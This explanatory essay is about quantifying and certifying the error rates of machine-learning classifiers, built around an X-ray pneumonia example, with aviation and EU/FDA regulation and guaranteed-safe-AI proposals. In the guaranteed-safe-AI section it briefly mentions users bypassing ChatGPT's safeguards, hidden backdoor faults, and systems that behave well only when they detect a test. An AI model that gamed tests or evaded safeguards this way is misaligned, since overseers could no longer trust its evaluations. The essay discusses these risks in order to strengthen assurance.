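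To use an assurance case as a prior, someone has to quantify confidence in it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, such as that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and recommends stating the degree of belief in the main claim as a probability. *CUBICS* (2026) combines Bayesian statistics with a calculus for uncertain opinions to estimate confidence in machine-learning components in particular situations.

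Design arguments are harder to make for a neural network, because Bloomfield and Rushby require a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could instead come from a simpler safety system built around the network, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify the simpler system by conventional means.

A mathematical proof is the third source, but it may contain a mistake or describe the system incorrectly. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a proof has shown a program to be free of faults, and knows nothing about the program if the proof is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, calculated the worst-case probability that the program fails on the next demand: 10% before any testing, 0.039% after 100 demands without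 a failure, and 0.0039% after 1,000. This kind of prior suits a program whose specification defines exactly what is correct, but not an X-ray classifier whose classes overlap, since no such classifier can be free of errors.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on one flight in 10 million, as claimed, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of the models whose certificates are wrong. If a second argument showed that the accident rate could be no worse than one in 10,000 even when the main claim is false, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

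Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case in which operation disproved an accepted safety claim. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, they argue that the risk bound a person can reasonably believe starts far above the one that regulators accept, then falls with accident-free use. The size of the initial gap depends on how often such claims are wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) propose studying the history of each kind of system to find that frequency, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in their 2011 retrospective that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

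### Whether the prior carries the certificate

Critics can object that a Bayesian certificate for a very low error rate mostly reflects what its author already believed. In the million-hour example, testing raised the probability only from 45.8% to 50%. Strigini acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. A company could also choose its prior to get the answer it wants. Some practitioners reject assigning probabilities to design faults altogether, because they consider it a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion.

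Defenders reply that leaving out the prior only hides the judgement. If the testing body publishes only its 5% figure, a buyer deciding whether to trust a certified classifier still needs some idea of what share of the classifiers developers submit are bad. A buyer who reads "95% confidence" in the X-ray classifier as a 95% probability has in effect adopted the uniform prior. Littlewood and Strigini add that revealing when the grounds for confidence are limited is a benefit of probabilistic arguments.

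This reply is convincing about the buyer's decision, but it does not show that the distribution-free certificate itself contains a hidden prior. The certificate's guarantee about how often the procedure errs holds whatever anyone believes. People make the judgement when they use the certificate to decide about one classifier. Conservative inference at least makes that judgement easy to dispute, because a buyer who thinks θ should be 50% instead of 90% can see that the company needs 3,270 clean X-rays instead of 830.

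### Priors and models that exclude the truth

More data usually corrects a poor prior, but it cannot correct a prior that gives the true error rate zero probability. Suppose a company's prior allows only error rates up to 0.1%, and the classifier then makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, a rate of 0.5%. The posterior concentrates just below 0.1%, and the certificate still gives a 100% probability that the error rate is at most 0.1%.

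A PAC-Bayes bound does not require the prior to be correct. A poorly chosen prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

The model of the data can also exclude the truth. The beta calculation assumes that every case has the same chance of an error, independently of the others. Suppose a scanner is faulty on one day in ten, and the classifier mislabels every image taken on those days and no others. If all 300 test images come from one day, there is a 90% chance that the test finds no errors. The uniform prior then gives a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%, when it is really 10%. The prior allows for an error rate of 10%, so the fault lies in the assumption that errors are independent. The distribution-free bound makes the same assumption and fails here too.

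*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad cite it as evidence that small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions.

In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad use a model in which each result may depend on the one before, and the assessor states a degree of belief in independence. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case probability of the claim rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls towards zero. An extremely long clean run can be more likely from a bad system that has very long trouble-free spells than from a good system with rare, scattered errors. The closer the assessor is to certain of independence, the longer the runs over which this analysis agrees with the ordinary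 one.

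## What a realistic certificate should claim

Every limit described so far depends on premises, such as independent test cases or an agreed meaning of "pneumonia". A company cannot make those premises true by doing more testing, but it can list them in the certificate so that a hospital can check which ones hold for its own patients.

### What belongs in it

A certificate has to identify one classifier exactly. Ammann (2026) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question. A version number is weak evidence of that, because the classifier's answers depend on everything between the scanner and the screen, including the program that shrinks the image, the network's weights, the threshold for answering "pneumonia" and any vote over noisy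 copies. The company can publish a hash of all these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

The company should list the kinds of images the classifier may receive and separately describe the test sample, because a classifier may accept bedside X-rays even if the test contained none. The description should include the hospitals, the years and how the company picked the images. The certificate should also state who or what supplied the labels, since the error rate depends on this.

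Each bound should come with its raw counts. A reader can use "50 errors in 10,000" to recompute the binomial bound at another confidence level or combine the result with a prior, but can't do either with "0.63%" alone. The company should also report how many classifiers it tried on the same sample, because the bound rises to 0.73% if this one was the best of twenty. If the company states a probability that this particular classifier meets a standard, it has to include the prior it used.

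Most of the certificate's premises can become false after the classifier is sold, so the certificate also needs a monitoring plan and a list of events that would invalidate it.

### A certificate for the X-ray classifier

The table is a complete certificate for the running example. Asterisks mark details invented for this table. The other figures come from earlier sections or from applying the binomial formula to counts given there.

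| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 2.3*, with a published hash of its files. It includes the program that shrinks each image, the network, and the vote over noisy copies (noise with a standard deviation of 0.25* per pixel). |
| Intended use | A second opinion for a doctor who also reads the X-ray*. |
| Images covered | Frontal chest X-rays from fixed machines*. The certificate does not extend to portable bedside machines*. |
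| Test sample | 10,000 X-rays, one per patient, which the company drew at random from the 2023–2025 archives of six hospitals*. No patient in the test sample is also in the training sample*. |
| Correct label | "Pneumonia" means bacterial pneumonia that a laboratory test confirmed*. Viral pneumonia counts as "no pneumonia". |
| Error rate | 50 errors, counting any abstention as an error*. At most 0.63% on the archive. |
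| Missed cases | 32 among 1,000 patients with pneumonia. At most 4.3%. |
| False alarms | 18 among 9,000 other patients. At most 0.30%. |
| Subgroups | No errors among 200 children*. At most 1.5%. The company named this group before the test and makes no claim about any other*. |
| Small changes to an image | Of 1,000 further X-rays, 900 had both a correct answer and a per-input certificate of radius 0.5*. At least 88.2% on the archive. |
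| Confidence level | 95% for each of the five bounds taken alone, and at least 75% for all five together. |
| Selection | The company fixed the classifier before testing and used each sample once. |
| Prior | None. |
| Untested assumptions | The test patients are independent draws. The laboratory results are correct. The running program carries out the vote as the proof assumes. |
| Local check | Before relying on the classifier, each hospital labels 1,000* of its own X-rays and computes its own bound. |
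| Monitoring | Doctors check 100 randomly chosen X-rays a week. Four or more errors raise an alarm. |
| End of validity | The certificate lapses if anyone changes the files, if the hospital changes its scanners or its definition of pneumonia, if the alarm goes off, or after 12 months*. |

If each of the five bounds has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. To have 95% confidence in all five at once, the company could compute each at 99%, which would raise the overall bound from 0.63% to 0.69%.

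The figures for children show why a certificate should report counts next to bounds. The bound for children is high only because the sample is small. The data don't show whether the classifier does better or worse on children, but a parent might conclude that it does worse after seeing only "at most 1.5%", or better after seeing only "no errors".

The certificate has no entry for the hospital's error rate, because the company has no data from the hospital. The hospital estimates that rate with the local check. Suppose it finds 9 errors in its 1,000 X-rays. This figure is invented, but it is close to the 0.95% expected if a quarter of the hospital's patients have pneumonia and nothing else differs. The upper bound on the hospital's error rate is then 1.6% at 95% confidence, and the hospital should use that instead of the 0.63%.

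### Three claims that go too far

The tests measured how often the classifier agrees with a laboratory result. Claiming that the model is safe would also require a definition of "safe" and an argument connecting a low error rate to it. Whether patients come to harm depends on what the staff do with the classifier's answers. If doctors stop reading the X-rays that the classifier clears, the patients whose cases it misses, 32 in 1,000, go home untreated. Doctors who read every image themselves may catch most of these cases.

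The classifier was 99.5% accurate on the test sample, but a claim about future patients also needs a distribution and a confidence level. The data support an accuracy of at least 99.37% on the archive. A hospital with more pneumonia, or a wider definition of it, should expect lower accuracy. The percentage also makes the classifier look better than it is, since a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 90% accurate on this archive.

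The claim "robust to attack" doesn't specify which changes to an image the proof covers. Even within a radius of 0.5, up to 11.8% of archive images may have a wrong answer or no certificate. An attacker has no reason to stay within that radius, and modestly brightening the whole image exceeds it. The claim also assumes that nobody has tampered with the network, as Murray did to produce false certificates.

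### What official schemes ask for

Aviation regulators come closest to asking for an error-rate certificate. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Objective LM-04 reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." These bounds are limits on the gap between a model's performance during development and in operation.

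EASA's example of such a bound uses the VC dimension, the measure of richness that Barber and colleagues applied to families of patient groups. For a model family with VC dimension d, trained on n examples, the gap is below

> √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. A VC dimension of 10,000 is small for a neural network. With 10,000 examples, it gives a gap of up to 83 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that for neural networks such bounds are often too large to use, and suggests computing a bound from a large test set in the meantime. The 0.63% in the X-ray certificate is a bound of that kind. A later objective, LM-14, asks applicants to check their bounds against the test data.

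Other parts of the concept paper match entries in the certificate. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in use, so each approved model stays fixed. It warns that retraining after a test may spoil the test set. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the training set. Allowing only one X-ray per patient is stricter, because EASA's rule alone would still let a company test on a second X-ray of a patient it trained on. EASA calls formal methods for robustness promising but so far "limited to local evaluations", which fairly describes per-input certificates.

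EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying collision-avoidance networks, the draft splits LM-04 into one objective to meet in advance and another to meet afterwards. The paper argues that statistical bounds for large networks are still too loose to satisfy the advance objective. A test-sample bound fits the later objective much better.

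A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the approach into detailed specifications, which EASA drafted in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each aviation domain. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA also suggests questions for national authorities to put to applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?" The questions also cover the data and labels, unusual conditions, monitoring after deployment and access to test evidence, but they do not include a request for a confidence level.

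The aviation industry has not finished its own standard for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on the subject in 2019. Its main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027.

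The EU AI Act, which covers many industries, is less specific about evidence. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and metrics. It requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate". Other articles cover matters such as risk management, but Article 15 itself sets no numerical threshold and does not require providers to state a confidence level or a test distribution. The claim "99.5% accurate" might therefore satisfy its wording on declared accuracy. However, the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* urges providers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", and a bare 99.5% arguably does not meet that standard.

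These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The later date covers medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. If the company lawfully sells its first copy before then, further copies are exempt until the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

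In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates X-ray classifiers as medical devices. Its December 2024 guidance covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future changes, such as retraining on new data, and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This relaxes the rule that a certificate lapses when the files change, but under Luo and Barber's limits, each retrained model still needs its own test. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance recommended confidence intervals and results for subgroups.

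### A stronger promise

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that claims based only on tests will not be good enough for AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic. They propose to combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
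- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof covering every input, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges as the verifier does more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, partly because tests can miss faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests may also miss a planted fault that is cryptographically hard to detect, or a system may recognise a test and behave well only during it. They also draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

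They concede that extensive testing can support some claims, such as a failure rate probably below one per million miles after a car has driven a million miles safely. At 95% confidence, though, that record only supports a limit of three failures per million miles. This is a weaker claim than the one they concede, so it helps their case.

Critics reply that most of the uncertainty lies in the world model and the specification, which a proof has to assume are correct. Suppose a verifier shows that a system causes harm at most once in a billion uses if the world model is right. If an engineer sees a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and cannot rule out harm in that case, they can only defend a limit of about 1% on the probability of harm. Proving a limit of one in a trillion would not change that. The X-ray classifier is also hard to certify, because its specification would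 have to define which images show pneumonia, and nobody can write that definition down.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a system for which the critics' objection is much weaker. The system warns pilots of other aircraft. The original software looks up its advice in very large tables, which the paper replaces with small neural networks. The paper defines about 38.6 million possible situations, runs the networks on all of them, and stores the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. On average, the networks alone give the correct turning advice in 99.65% of situations and the correct climbing or descending advice in 97.77%. With the stored corrections, the system matches the original tables in every one of these situations. The result needs no confidence level because it comes from checking all the situations, not a sample.

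Uncertainty remains in the places the critics would expect. Real aircraft move continuously, but the system treats each situation as the nearest one on its list, with no proof about the situations in between. The part that gives turning advice assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the official standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. The tables might also contain bad advice, which the networks would reproduce perfectly. The paper presents its system as a demonstration of the method on a reduced problem, and its claim of zero error is sound within those limits.

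Specifications are harder to get right when they start as ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It finds that automatic translation into formal specifications usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so verification "risks false assurance". In one of these studies, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably make tasks end safely.

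Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. Their definition requires the world model to include only effects that matter to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. A model that treats every unknown object as a pedestrian is inaccurate, but a proof that the car hits nobody in that model still counts. The verifier can also use several world models at once. Tests also have hidden assumptions, mainly that the inputs in use resemble the tested ones, whereas a formal model's assumptions are written down.

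*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more abstract objection. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper proves that if cases can be arbitrarily complex, no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. This limits completeness, so every certificate the verifier issues can still be true. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to verify, so the theorem is a much weaker argument against guaranteed safety than doubts about the world model are.

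The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a programme launched in 2024 under Dalrymple by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the programme stopped choosing teams to train specialised models because general models were acquiring the necessary skills faster than expected. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it has moved £18 million to software tools for verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

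The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, with a formally verified firewall as one proposed demonstration. Dalrymple gives speed of impact as a reason and does not say that the original idea failed. But people can often specify software exactly, so the new focus also avoids the hardest part of the critics' objection. Ammann accepts the critics' main point about where the uncertainty lies. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds ways for people to examine both.

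For now, proof and testing suit different problems. A proof can rule out failures far too rare to test for, provided engineers can specify the correct answers and cover all the inputs. When the correct answer comes from a patient's laboratory result, evaluators have to collect those results and test the classifier against them.

### What a hedged certificate can settle

The X-ray certificate helps a hospital manager with several decisions, though the manager might conclude from its seventeen entries that the company has promised nothing. The figures below for rivals, doctors and standards are invented.

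One decision is which product to buy. Suppose a rival advertises a perfect score, and its certificate shows that it was tested on 300 X-rays of similar patients. That supports an error rate of at most 1%, compared with 0.63% for the classifier that made 50 errors. The rival may well be better, but the evidence for it is weaker. The manager can ask for more test results, and about 480 cases in total with no errors would support the same 0.63% limit.

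The manager also has to decide what the classifier may do. With 100,000 X-rays a year and pneumonia in a quarter of patients, the hospital sees 25,000 cases a year. If pneumonia looks the same there as in the archive, the classifier would miss about 800 of these cases at the miss rate measured in the test, and almost 1,100 at the certified limit of 4.3%. These figures rule out letting the classifier clear patients alone if the hospital's doctors miss 2% of cases, but they give the hospital a strong reason to let the classifier check the doctors' work if the doctors miss 10%.

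The same counts rule out some other uses. In the test, 968 of the 986 patients that the classifier flagged had pneumonia, so a flag was strong evidence of the disease. In a screening programme for healthy people, where perhaps one person in 1,000 has pneumonia, the same rates would produce about two false alarms for every true case.

If a classifier does not meet a standard, the hospital can test it more or improve it. With 9 errors in 1,000 local X-rays, the bound on the classifier's error rate is 1.6%, so it meets a standard of 2% but not one of 1%. If it kept making errors at the same rate, the hospital would have to label about 27,000 X-rays before the bound fell to 1%, and improving the classifier might well cost less. More testing would not bring the bound below 0.8% unless the true error rate is below 0.8% and the first 1,000 X-rays overstated it by chance.

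The lapse conditions specify in advance when the hospital should stop using the classifier. If technicians replace a scanner, the hospital goes back to reading its X-rays without the classifier and labels another 1,000 before using it again.
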